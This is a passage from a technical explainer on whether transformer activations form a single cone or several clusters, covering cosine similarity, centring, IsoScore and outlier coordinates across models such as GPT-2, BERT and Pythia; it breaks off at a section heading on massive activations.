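# Cluster structure in transformer activations: one cone or several clusters

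## What the cone and cluster pictures say

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It represents each piece of the text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer of the network adds something to that vector. The vectors hold the results of the computation so far, so researchers who want to explain a model's behaviour often start by studying how its vectors are arranged in space.

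Researchers have described that arrangement in two ways. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported that the vectors point in roughly the same direction from the origin, as though they filled a narrow cone. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, reported isolated clusters in vectors of the same kind. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) still takes the cone as established background, while Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the space as thousands of separate regions. The same set of vectors can form both a cone and clusters, because a cone depends on their directions from the origin and clusters depend on the distances between them.

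### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 50,257 vocabulary entries, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256, according to *VASAE* (2026). Each entry is a token type, and each appearance of it in a text is a token occurrence. A page of English may contain thirty occurrences of the type "the".

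The model first looks up a stored vector, the embedding, for each token's type. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in the way most researchers now do. The embedding begins a running total, called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts take the running total as input and add their output to it. At any depth, the vector at a position is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every vocabulary entry, and those scores give its prediction.

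An activation is the residual-stream vector of one token occurrence at one layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 12,000 activations, each a point in 768-dimensional space. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers and 2,880 dimensions.

One token type produces many activations because attention mixes in the context. Ethayarajh's example is the word "dog" in "A panda dog is running on the road" and in a sentence about a dog with bacon on its back. Both occurrences start from the same stored embedding. In GPT-2, a position can draw only on what precedes it, so the first "dog" takes in "A panda" and the second takes in only "A". BERT, a Google model that uses context from both directions, can also mix in the road and the bacon. In practice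 the two vectors differ, whereas identical vectors would mean that context had no effect on them.

### Directions and distances

Both pictures rest on a few elementary operations. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

$$x \cdot y = x_1 y_1 + x_2 y_2 + \dots + x_d y_d$$

The length of a vector, $\|x\|$, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, and Euclidean distance is the length of the difference:

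$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}, \qquad \text{distance}(x,y) = \|x - y\|$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so a vector and its tenfold multiple have cosine 1. Euclidean distance depends on both direction and length, so the two measures can change differently in real models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, followed activations through Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and found middle layers in which an activation turns towards its final direction while its Euclidean distance from the final vector hardly changes. This can happen when a change in length offsets the effect of the turn on the distance.

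The mean vector of a set of activations is their average, coordinate by coordinate. Centring subtracts it from every activation. This leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, because the mean cancels in $x - y$. Cosines can change a great deal, because centring moves the point from which we measure angles. If the mean is far from the origin compared with the spread of the activations, they all point in similar directions before centring and are spread around the origin afterwards.

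Analysts centre activations by subtracting their average over tokens, but the gpt-oss models, for instance, do not. These models rescale each activation by its root mean square before every attention and feed-forward step, which fixes its length as measured from the origin. A direction that all activations share therefore reaches the next layer, so centred activations differ slightly from what that layer receives.

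Activations form a cone if they point in similar directions from the origin, so that randomly chosen pairs have high cosine similarity. Ethayarajh measured this with the average cosine over random pairs. The average would be 0 if all directions were equally likely, and the closer it is to 1, the narrower the cone. Activations form clusters if they fall into groups whose members are closer to one another than to the rest, with a sparser region between the groups. The definition requires this gap because any cloud of points can be divided into compact pieces, and without a gap the choice of where to divide it is arbitrary.

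### A cloud with a cone and two clusters

A small artificial example has both properties. Build each activation from three parts:

$$x_i = m + s_i c + n_i$$

Here $m$ is a shared mean of length 3, and $c$ is a vector of length 1. The sign $s_i$ is $+1$ for half the points and $-1$ for the other half, which gives two opposite cluster centres. The noise $n_i$ has length 1 and a random direction chosen separately for each point. All the parts are at right angles to one another.

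The vectors $m$ and $c$ are orthogonal by choice, while the noise vectors of two different points are nearly orthogonal because the dimension is high. Mudarisov and colleagues note that the dot product of two random unit vectors in $D$ dimensions averages 0 with variance $1/D$. In 768 dimensions its typical size is about 0.036, small enough to leave out of the sums below. In three dimensions it would be 0.58, so a sketch on paper gives a poor idea of such a cloud.

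Every point has squared length 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Two points in the same cluster share the mean and the cluster centre, so their dot product is 9 + 1 = 10 and their cosine is 10/11, or 0.91. Two points in opposite clusters share the mean but have opposite centres, so their dot product is 9 − 1 = 8 and their cosine is 8/11, or 0.73. Random pairs fall into each case about equally often, so the average cosine is 0.82. This is a marked cone by Ethayarajh's measure, and every point lies about 25 degrees from the shared mean.

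The mean vector of the cloud is $m$, because the two cluster centres cancel and the noise averages to zero. Centring the cloud subtracts $m$ from each point and leaves $s_i c + n_i$, with squared length 2. The cosine becomes 1/2 within a cluster and −1/2 between clusters, and the average is 0. Centring therefore removes the cone but keeps the clusters. Points in the same cluster are still 1.41 apart, and points in opposite clusters are still 2.45 apart.

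Dropping one ingredient at a time separates the two properties.

| Cloud | Cosines before centring | Cosines after centring | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, centres ±1, noise 1 | 0.91 and 0.73 (average 0.82) | 0.5 and −0.5 (average 0) | 1.41 and 2.45 |
| Mean 3, noise 1.41, no centres | 0.82 | 0 | 2 |
| Centres ±1, noise 1, no mean | 0.5 and −0.5 (average 0) | 0.5 and −0.5 (average 0) | 1.41 and 2.45 |
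| Noise 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The clouds in the top two rows have the same average cosine and the same average squared distance, 4, although one has two clusters and the other has none. Averages of this kind can't distinguish them. Doing so requires looking at the distribution of individual cosines or distances, which in the clustered cloud group around two separate values.

The example is tidier than real data, and its equal split between clusters makes the result look better. If 90% of the points belong to one cluster, the mean vector moves towards that cluster. After centring, the cosine within the large cluster falls to 0.04, while the cosine within the small one rises to 0.76. Centred cosines therefore depend on how much of each cluster the analyst happened to sample, even though the distances between points do not change.

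The large shared mean, at least, does appear in real models. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that enter the last feed-forward step of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model. Nearly all had a positive cosine with their mean vector, while their cosines with another prominent direction were weaker and took both signs. After the researchers subtracted the mean, the values came much closer to a bell curve. Similarly, according to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), Biś and colleagues found in 2021 that token embeddings were spread almost evenly around their centre, and attributed the apparent cone mainly to a common shift away from the origin. That result may not hold for activations, because embeddings are stored vectors that context has not yet acted on.

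Much of the literature discusses this in terms of isotropy, an even spread over all directions, and anisotropy, its absence. These terms are ambiguous because a cloud can be isotropic by one measure and not by another. After centring, the artificial cloud has an average cosine of 0, so it is isotropic by the cosine measure. But its variance is very uneven, because the single direction $c$ has as much variance as all the hundreds of noise dimensions combined. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (2024) argues that isotropy, strictly measured as even variance, is incompatible with clusters.

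### Other shapes the data may take

A cone and several clusters are not the only possibilities. Once the mean is removed, the remaining activations may form one round cloud, as in the second row of the table, or one cloud that is longer in some directions than in others.

The activations may also lie along a continuous curve or sheet. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position in the text to the token embedding, and these position vectors trace a kind of helix. The ICLR blog post *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* shows the helix again in the model's middle layers, using activations averaged over many texts. A clustering program would split the helix into arcs and label each one a cluster, even though there is no gap between neighboring positions such as 200 and 201.

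There may also be one dense mass with a few distant points. The same blog post found that the first token of a text has an extremely long activation in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMa, long enough to hide all other structure in a plot, so many of the post's pictures leave that token out. Such a point also distorts the mean. Adding a single point of length 3,000 in a new direction to 999 points of the artificial cloud shifts the mean vector by 3, as much as the length of the original shared mean. A clustering program set to find two groups may well put the distant point in one and everything else in the other.

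Telling these shapes apart in a real model is hard, as an experiment by Mudarisov and colleagues illustrates. They took the final activation of each of 1,024 text passages in six open models and fitted several shapes to part of this set. They then tested each shape on a separate task, which was to predict how often an activation from an earlier layer lies closer, by cosine, to the final activations of other passages than to that of its own passage.

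A single cloud with uneven spread predicted this best in five of the six models. A mixture of cones did better than a single cone in all six, but given the uneven cloud's results, that isn't clear evidence for clusters. In Qwen2.5-7B the average error, in powers of ten, was 0.64 for one cone, 0.19 for the mixture and 0.14 for the uneven cloud. When the researchers resampled the test documents, the uneven cloud remained clearly better than the mixture in three models, and the difference was inconclusive in the other three. The mixture was at somewhat of a disadvantage because it was limited to 64 components, and its fit was still improving at that point for several models. For these final activations, the result fairly firmly rules out a single plain cone with no internal structure.

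Fitting many regions to activations also doesn't show whether the activations form separate clusters. Shafran and colleagues fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and directions of spread, to 100 million activations from a layer of Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. A model of this type returns as many regions as the analyst requests, whether or not gaps separate them. When the researchers compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% had at least one neighbour on the same theme. For example, neighbouring regions about happiness and surprise belonged to a wider area of emotions. That wider area could be several tight clusters close together, or one continuous area that the model divided into many regions. A simple classifier's accuracy at detecting a concept from activations doesn't resolve this either, because, as *Meaning Contracts* points out, it doesn't show whether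 the concept occupies a point, a round cloud or an uneven neighbourhood.

Whether activations form one cone or several clusters matters in practice. A search system that ranks texts by cosine similarity may treat 0.73 as a close match, but two points from opposite clusters in the artificial cloud have that similarity. If an explanation of a model sorts its activations into categories when they actually vary continuously, the category boundaries come from the clustering program.

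To describe a particular model and layer, an analyst starts with the cone, measuring how high the cosine similarities between activations are and finding which coordinates and tokens make them high. It makes sense to divide the activations into groups only after this. The analyst then scores the division, for instance with silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. Groups that score well still need an interpretation, so the analyst checks whether they follow token type or context, how they change from layer to layer, and whether an untrained network also produces them. Finally, the analyst alters the activations to see whether the model's predictions change.

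## Measuring whether activations lie in a cone

The usual test for a cone is the average cosine of random pairs of activations from one layer. The two activations in a pair should come from different texts, because activations from the same text share much of their context. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) compared activations within a single prompt and saw cosines rise from layer to layer in Llama. The rise did not appear between different prompts, and *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) attributes it to the shared context.

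### The average cosine of random pairs

Ethayarajh brought this measurement to transformers while studying how much context changes a word's vector. If two occurrences of a word have a cosine similarity of 0.95, context has changed the vector little in a space where unrelated words average 0, but a great deal in a space where they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore computed a baseline from random words for each layer.

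Ethayarajh tested BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network without attention. The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, and Ethayarajh kept only words that occur in at least five different contexts, then computed the average for each layer from a random sample of 1,000 word occurrences. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT's and ELMo's averages also tended to be higher in later layers, though the average in BERT's last layer was well below that of the layer before it. Only ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its spelling alone, had an average near 0.

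Ethayarajh described these activations as a narrow cone, an image taken from *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017). That paper studied static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context. Skip-gram with negative sampling trains a small model to tell real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. The word vectors lay in a narrow cone, opposite the vectors for the neighbouring words, and how concentrated they were depended on the ratio of real to random pairs. Related training methods did not necessarily produce a cone. Skip-gram models have neither layers nor attention, so a cone does not require a transformer.

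Comparing all pairs among a million activations would take about 500 billion cosines. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, avoid this with a short piece of algebra. Scale each of the $n$ activations to length 1, call the results $\hat{u}_i$, and add them up:

$$\text{average cosine} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i \hat{u}_i\right\|^2 - n}{n^2 - n}$$

The squared length of the sum includes the dot product of each vector with itself as well as with every other vector, so the formula subtracts the $n$ self-products. These are a small fraction of the $n^2$ products when $n$ is large, so the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the mean unit vector.

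If the average cosine between pairs of activations is $a$, their average cosine with their shared direction is $\sqrt{a}$. An average of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees from that direction, GPT-2's 0.6 to about 39 degrees, and 0.2 to about 63 degrees. An average of 0.2 is far above chance in a space of several hundred dimensions, but "narrow cone" is a misleading name for activations at such a wide angle.

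### What the average cosine leaves out

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) argues against using the average cosine to measure isotropy, which in statistics means even variance around the mean. The average cosine rises when the whole cloud of points moves away from the origin and returns to about 0 after centring, whatever shape the cloud has.

The mean's distance from the origin, relative to the spread, explains much of Ethayarajh's result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports both quantities for GPT-2, using one averaged activation per token type. The length of the overall mean grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. A token type's typical distance from that mean is about 0.8 times the mean's length in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last layer.

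If the deviations are at right angles to the mean and to one another, a ratio of $r$ implies an average cosine of $1/(1+r^2)$. The average cosine is then 0.61 for the early and middle layers and 0.92 for the last, close to what Ethayarajh measured on other text seven years earlier. The agreement is rough because averaging over occurrences removes some of the spread. In Google's Gemma-2, the ratio starts above 1 and settles at 0.6 to 0.7. This implies an average cosine of about 0.7, which means a wider cone than the last-layer value of 0.92 does.

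The objection is correct about isotropy, but it is not evidence against a cone, because whether activations lie in a cone depends only on their directions from the origin. A high average cosine similarity does not imply that the activations vary in only a few directions.

Rudman and colleagues also recomputed the average cosine with 250,000 pairs and found the models much less cone-like than earlier studies had. They suspected sampling noise, since some earlier work had used as few as 1,000 pairs. But noise can't explain a large gap, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Differences in the text, or in which tokens each study included, are more likely causes. Rudman and colleagues also plot one minus the average cosine, so values near 0 on their curves indicate a strong cone.

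### IsoScore

Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore to measure isotropy in the statistical sense. It runs from 0 (all the variance in one direction) to 1 (equal variance in every direction). The calculation for a cloud in $n$ dimensions has five steps. The worked example uses a two-dimensional cloud with variances 3 and 1.

1. Rotate the cloud to its principal components, the uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance, and list the variances $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$. Here they are (3, 1).
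2. Rescale the list to length $\sqrt{n}$, so that the overall size of the cloud has no effect: $\hat\lambda = \sqrt{n}\,\lambda/\|\lambda\|$. This gives (1.34, 0.45).
3. Measure the distance from equal variances, and divide by the largest distance possible: $\delta = \|\hat\lambda - \mathbf{1}\| / \sqrt{2(n-\sqrt{n})}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The distance is 0.65, the maximum is 1.08, and $\delta$ is 0.60.
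4. Convert this into a number of dimensions in use: $k = (n - \delta^2(n-\sqrt{n}))^2/n$, which is 1.6.
5. Rescale so that one dimension scores 0 and all $n$ score 1: $\text{IsoScore} = (k-1)/(n-1)$, which is 0.6.

Rudman and colleagues obtained $k$ = 1.61 on a random sample from such a cloud. With variances of 75 and 1, $k$ fell to 1.03.

The formula looks more complicated than it is. Expanding the squared distance in step 3 makes most terms cancel, and what remains is

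$$k = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_n)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_n^2}$$

Physicists call this quantity the participation ratio. For variances 3 and 1, it is 16/10, or 1.6 again. It does not depend on the mean vector if the analyst centres the data before finding the principal components. Without centring, the leading direction may be that of the mean. In Qwen3-0.6B, Cao and colleagues found that the mean vector aligned most closely with the leading direction of the uncentred data.

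Rudman and colleagues applied IsoScore to every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using text from Wikipedia. Every score was below 0.18, and the scores for GPT and GPT-2 were close to 0. In 768 dimensions, a score of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 equally used directions, so activations that score near 0.18 are far from lying on a line or a plane.

The scores did not fall significantly from early to late layers, so the activations do not seem to lose dimensions in GPT-2's last layers. This suggests that the cone narrows there mainly because the mean moves outward faster than the spread grows.

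### Comparing the measures on known clouds

A third measure, the mean-norm ratio, is the length of the mean activation divided by the average activation length. It is 1 if all activations point in the same direction and 0 if they sum to zero. When all activations have the same length, the ratio is the square root of the average cosine.

Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) report both measures for three code models in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*. In these models the mean-norm ratio is nearly the square root of the average cosine, so it adds almost no information. Across the layers of CodeLlama, for example, the average cosine runs from 0.74 to 0.97 and the mean-norm ratio from 0.85 to 0.99.

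The four artificial clouds from the previous section, in 768 dimensions, show where the measures part company.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Mean-norm ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, centres ±1, noise 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.004 |
| Mean 3, noise 1.41, no centres | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Centres ±1, noise 1, no mean | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Noise 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second cloud forms a marked cone and is almost perfectly isotropic around its mean, while the third has no cone and is extremely uneven. Whether activations form a cone therefore can't be inferred from how evenly they spread around their mean, or vice versa, and a study that reports only one of these measures gives an incomplete description.

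IsoScore does not detect clusters either. The first and third clouds score low because they have large variance in the direction that separates the two centres, but a single elongated cloud with the same variance in that direction and no gap in the middle would score the same.

A single very long activation can distort two of the three measures. Adding the distant point of length 3,000 from the previous section to 999 points of the noise-only cloud leaves the average cosine at about 0. But it raises the mean-norm ratio from 0 to 0.75, as if there were a cone, and lowers IsoScore from 1.00 to practically 0. The first token of a text often has such an activation, so the mean-norm ratio and IsoScore also need to be calculated without it.

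Small samples also lower IsoScore. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, drew samples from a 768-dimensional cloud whose true score was 0.86 and found that the score came out too low unless the sample was much larger than the number of dimensions. For bell-shaped data the error follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{k_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of activations. With $N$ = 700, their cloud would score about 0.44. The error is small if the activations use far fewer directions than there are samples: 5,000 activations that use 100 directions would appear to use 98. Rudman and Eickhoff's remedy, IsoScore\*, blends the variances of the small sample with those of a much larger one.

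An experiment on current models confirms that the two kinds of measure can change separately. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued training nine Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on ten African languages. One version of the training penalised high cosines between final-layer activations, and another penalised low IsoScore\* values.

The cosine penalty lowered the final-layer average cosine in Qwen3-8B by 0.69 and left IsoScore unchanged to three decimal places. The isotropy penalty raised IsoScore in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.027, while the average cosine fell by 0.049, compared with 0.020 under ordinary training. The cosine penalty also gave better task results in the larger models, though most of the gains were small.

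### Whether every transformer has a cone

Ethayarajh suspected that the cone was inherent in mixing context into word vectors, or at least a by-product of it. Later researchers attributed it to rare tokens in the vocabulary. A rare token is almost never the correct next token, so training pushes its vector away from the activations, and pushing many rare tokens the same way could produce a shared shift. If that were the whole explanation, models without rare tokens should have little or no cone.

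Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured the average cosine similarity between activations in language models that read characters or bytes. All of the models had a high average in at least one layer, and those that also predict characters or bytes tended to have the highest values.

The researchers then tested speech and image models. In three speech models, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer averaged at least 0.2. Results were mixed among four image transformers. MiT had averages near 0, and ViT had low averages in every layer. Among the convolutional image networks, which combine neighbouring pixels and do not use attention, only ResNet-50 had a cone.

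Godey and colleagues trace the cone to how attention develops during training. Attention computes a query vector and a key vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them, so large dot products let attention concentrate on a few positions.

Across training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a reproduction of BERT, the average query and average key of most attention heads came to point in the same or opposite directions. Their dot products grew in magnitude, and attention became more concentrated. In a separate test on an untrained transformer block, adding a common vector to all inputs also made attention more concentrated.

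Godey and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They do not show that sharp attention requires a shared drift, or that the drift of queries and keys causes the cone in the residual stream. Static word vectors and ELMo formed cones without self-attention, so self-attention can't be the only cause.

They also conclude that the cone does not always occur with a displaced mean, because in several models the average cosine did not correlate across layers with the length of the mean activation. That test did not account for the length of the individual activations. When the mean's length is measured relative to theirs, a displaced mean is nearly the same thing as a high average cosine, as the formula with the summed unit vectors shows.

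Machina and Mercer's title contradicts that of Godey and colleagues. Machina and Mercer studied the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on public data and released with their checkpoints. They computed averages over large parts of the training text rather than over a sample of a few thousand words.

The largest model they measured in this way, Pythia-6.9B, had an average cosine of only 0.14 at its output. Its averages were high in the middle layers but fell sharply in the last transformer layer and in the final layer normalisation. In the two smallest models, the averages were low in the middle layers and rose sharply at the end.

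The two sets of results are compatible. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if at least one layer has a high average, whereas Machina and Mercer classify it by its output after the final layer normalisation. Pythia-6.9B is anisotropic by the first criterion and isotropic by the second. The two groups also apply the labels differently, since Godey and colleagues call speech models with averages of 0.2 very anisotropic, while Machina and Mercer call an average of 0.14 isotropic.

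Part of Machina and Mercer's evidence comes from applying a second measure, the partition score, to the stored vectors that the model uses to read in tokens and to score its predictions. These vectors are not activations, and their shift may have a separate cause. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* credits Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) with tracing the shift in the prediction vectors to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights.

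The final layer normalisation does help to explain the low values at Pythia's output. It takes an activation $h$, subtracts the average $\mu$ of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, and adds a learned vector $b$:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Here $g$ holds the learned multipliers. Because $b$ is the same for every token, it creates a cone by itself if it is long enough. If the activations had no other shared direction, $b$ would produce an average cosine of about $\|b\|^2/(\|b\|^2 + \|g\|^2)$, which is 0.2 if $b$ is half as long as $g$ and 0.01 if $b$ is a tenth as long.

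Machina and Mercer found that $b$ is short relative to $g$ in the large Pythia models but not in the two smallest. It is unclear why only the large ones show this. They suspect that storing the input vectors separately from the prediction vectors, as Pythia does, helps. GPT-NeoX-20B also stores them separately and has a similar design and similar training data, but its prediction vectors are clearly less isotropic by the partition score than those of the large Pythia models.

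Measurements at training checkpoints show that the cone can widen as well as narrow. In Pythia-70M, the last-layer average rose sharply in the middle third of training and slowly afterwards. In Pythia-410M, it fell for the first two thirds, rose, and then fell again.

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied ten models. They measured how much of the gradient, the signal that updates the weights, fell along the main directions of variation among early activations. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, these directions carried 21 times as much gradient energy early in training as an equal number of other directions, but only 2.3 times as much late in training. Bernas and colleagues conclude that training produces the anisotropy early and largely preserves it.

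Some of that excess follows from the method. The gradient for a weight matrix is the product of the error signal and the activation, so directions in which activations vary more tend to receive more gradient. The study also centres the activations first, which removes their shared mean, so it provides evidence about uneven variance but little about when the cone appears.

Measurements from 2026 show strong cones in the middle layers of many models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) covers five model families, including BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3. The average cosine at mid-depth exceeded 0.85 in every model and reached 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. It dropped sharply in the final two layers of the four families named here. Meyer and Buys found a similar pattern in Gemma 3, where cosines were high through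 most of the network and fell steeply at the end. GPT-2, the model that the cone claim was first based on, is a poor guide to newer models because its cosines rise in the last layers.

Some measurements give lower values. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports averages of about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model and about 0.8 for a Pythia model, with little change across layers. It compares only the last token of each prompt and excludes the last layer. A sample of last tokens differs from a sample of all tokens, most obviously because it never includes the first token of a longer text.

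Averaging over tokens has the opposite effect. Diera and colleagues represent each program by the mean of its activations, which cancels much of the difference between tokens. In the artificial cloud with a mean of 3 and no centres, averaging 100 points at a time would raise the average cosine from 0.82 to 0.998.

The average cosine between activations also depends on the text. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, kept the final tokens of each sequence the same and shuffled the long passage before them in increasingly large windows. The average cosine among the final tokens' activations rose as the passage became harder to compress. This happened in transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids of the two, though the effect was smaller in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B.

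The language of the text also affects the width of the cone. Meyer and Buys found a rank correlation of −0.95 between the amount of web text available in a language and its average cosine in the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so languages with less web text tended to have narrower cones. Any single measurement of a model's cone therefore depends on the text the analyst chose as well as on the model.

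### Taking the measurement

For a given model, these choices make the result interpretable and comparable with other studies:

- **Sample:** Draw single token occurrences from many texts of the kind the model will process, and pair them across texts. Use many more activations than dimensions if IsoScore is to be reliable. Calculate everything with and without the first token of each text.
- **Layer:** Measure every layer, since the middle and the end often disagree. State whether the activations come from after the attention part, where Sun and Hsieh take them, or after the feed-forward part.
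- **Normalisation:** Measure the last layer both before and after the final layer normalisation. Some software returns the last layer's vectors after normalisation and all the others before it, which can look like a sudden change in the model.
- **Report:** Give the average cosine before centring, together with IsoScore and the length of the mean relative to the spread. After centring, plot the individual cosines instead of averaging them.

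## Finding the coordinates and tokens that produce the cone

A high average cosine can come from small agreements across hundreds of coordinates, or almost entirely from a single coordinate with a very large value. The very long activations of a few tokens, especially the first token in a text, also distort the apparent structure. An analyst needs to find these coordinates and tokens before dividing a layer's activations into clusters, because either can produce a division by itself.

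### Splitting the average cosine by coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the average cosine into one contribution per coordinate. They write the cosine of two activations $u$ and $v$ as a sum over coordinates:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The $i$-th term is the contribution of coordinate $i$. Averaging it over many random pairs and dividing by the average cosine gives that coordinate's share of the cone. If all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 contributed equally, each would have a share of 0.13%.

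When pairs of activations are drawn independently, a coordinate's average contribution to their cosine similarity is the square of its mean, computed after scaling every activation to length 1. A coordinate therefore contributes a lot if its values are large and mostly have the same sign. If its large positive and negative values nearly cancel, it contributes almost nothing to the average, though it can still strongly affect individual cosines.

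Timkey and van Schijndel examined four models, each with 12 layers and 768 coordinates: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet (a model trained to predict words in varying orders). They ran random Wikipedia articles through each model in pieces of 128 tokens, collected 85,000 tokens and drew 500,000 random pairs. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate accounted for 76% of the average cosine, and the top three accounted for 97%. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, one coordinate accounted for at least 99%. In two older models with one fixed vector per word, the largest share was about 11%.

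They also removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. If this $r^2$ is near 1, the same pairs look similar with or without those coordinates.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | $r^2$ after removing one | $r^2$ after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
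| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

Removing one of the 768 coordinates in BERT's layer 11 leaves cosines that account for only about 5% of the variation in the original cosines. The token pairs ranked most similar in that layer are therefore mostly pairs with similar values in that coordinate. In GPT-2's layer 11, three coordinates contribute almost equally to the cosines, so removing one changes them little, but removing all three changes them a great deal.

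Clustering usually relies on distances, which outlier coordinates can dominate too. When the three highest-variance coordinates were removed from GPT-2's layer 9, the $r^2$ between the old and new distances was 0.002. The first token of each piece of text probably explains much of this. Only about 1.6% of random pairs include it, but in GPT-2's middle layers it is so far from every other token that those pairs account for most of the variation in distance. The published distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer, which looks like a copying error, so only the GPT-2 and BERT distance results are usable.

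The same cone can come from one coordinate or from all of them, depending on the choice of axes. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore go too far, as a statement about geometry, when they conclude that the cone is an artefact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates. Any shared mean lies along one direction, and rotating the axes can spread that direction over all the coordinates without changing any cosine. In the artificial cloud with a mean of length 3, one coordinate would supply the whole average cosine of 0.82 if the mean lay along an axis, and all 768 would supply equal shares if it pointed diagonally.

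The experiment shows that in these trained models the shared direction lies close to a few coordinate axes. With five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. An analyst can therefore find the main source of the cone by listing the coordinate means, and test its influence by leaving out a few coordinates.

### Whether the model uses these coordinates

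A coordinate can dominate cosine similarity without dominating the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers. They measured the change in the model's predicted probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between influence on the cosine and influence on predictions was smaller in BERT, and zeroing an outlier coordinate often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one.

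This result covers only the end of the network. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which zeroing even the few largest values in a trained model made it collapse. The model may need these values to be large without needing them to vary. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) replaced the most extreme coordinates in a middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-2 with their average values. Next-token loss rose by only 0.086, and the top prediction stayed the same at 87% of positions.

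An outlier coordinate can therefore be essential to the computation and still tell an analyst little about how one word differs from another.

### Massive activations and the first token

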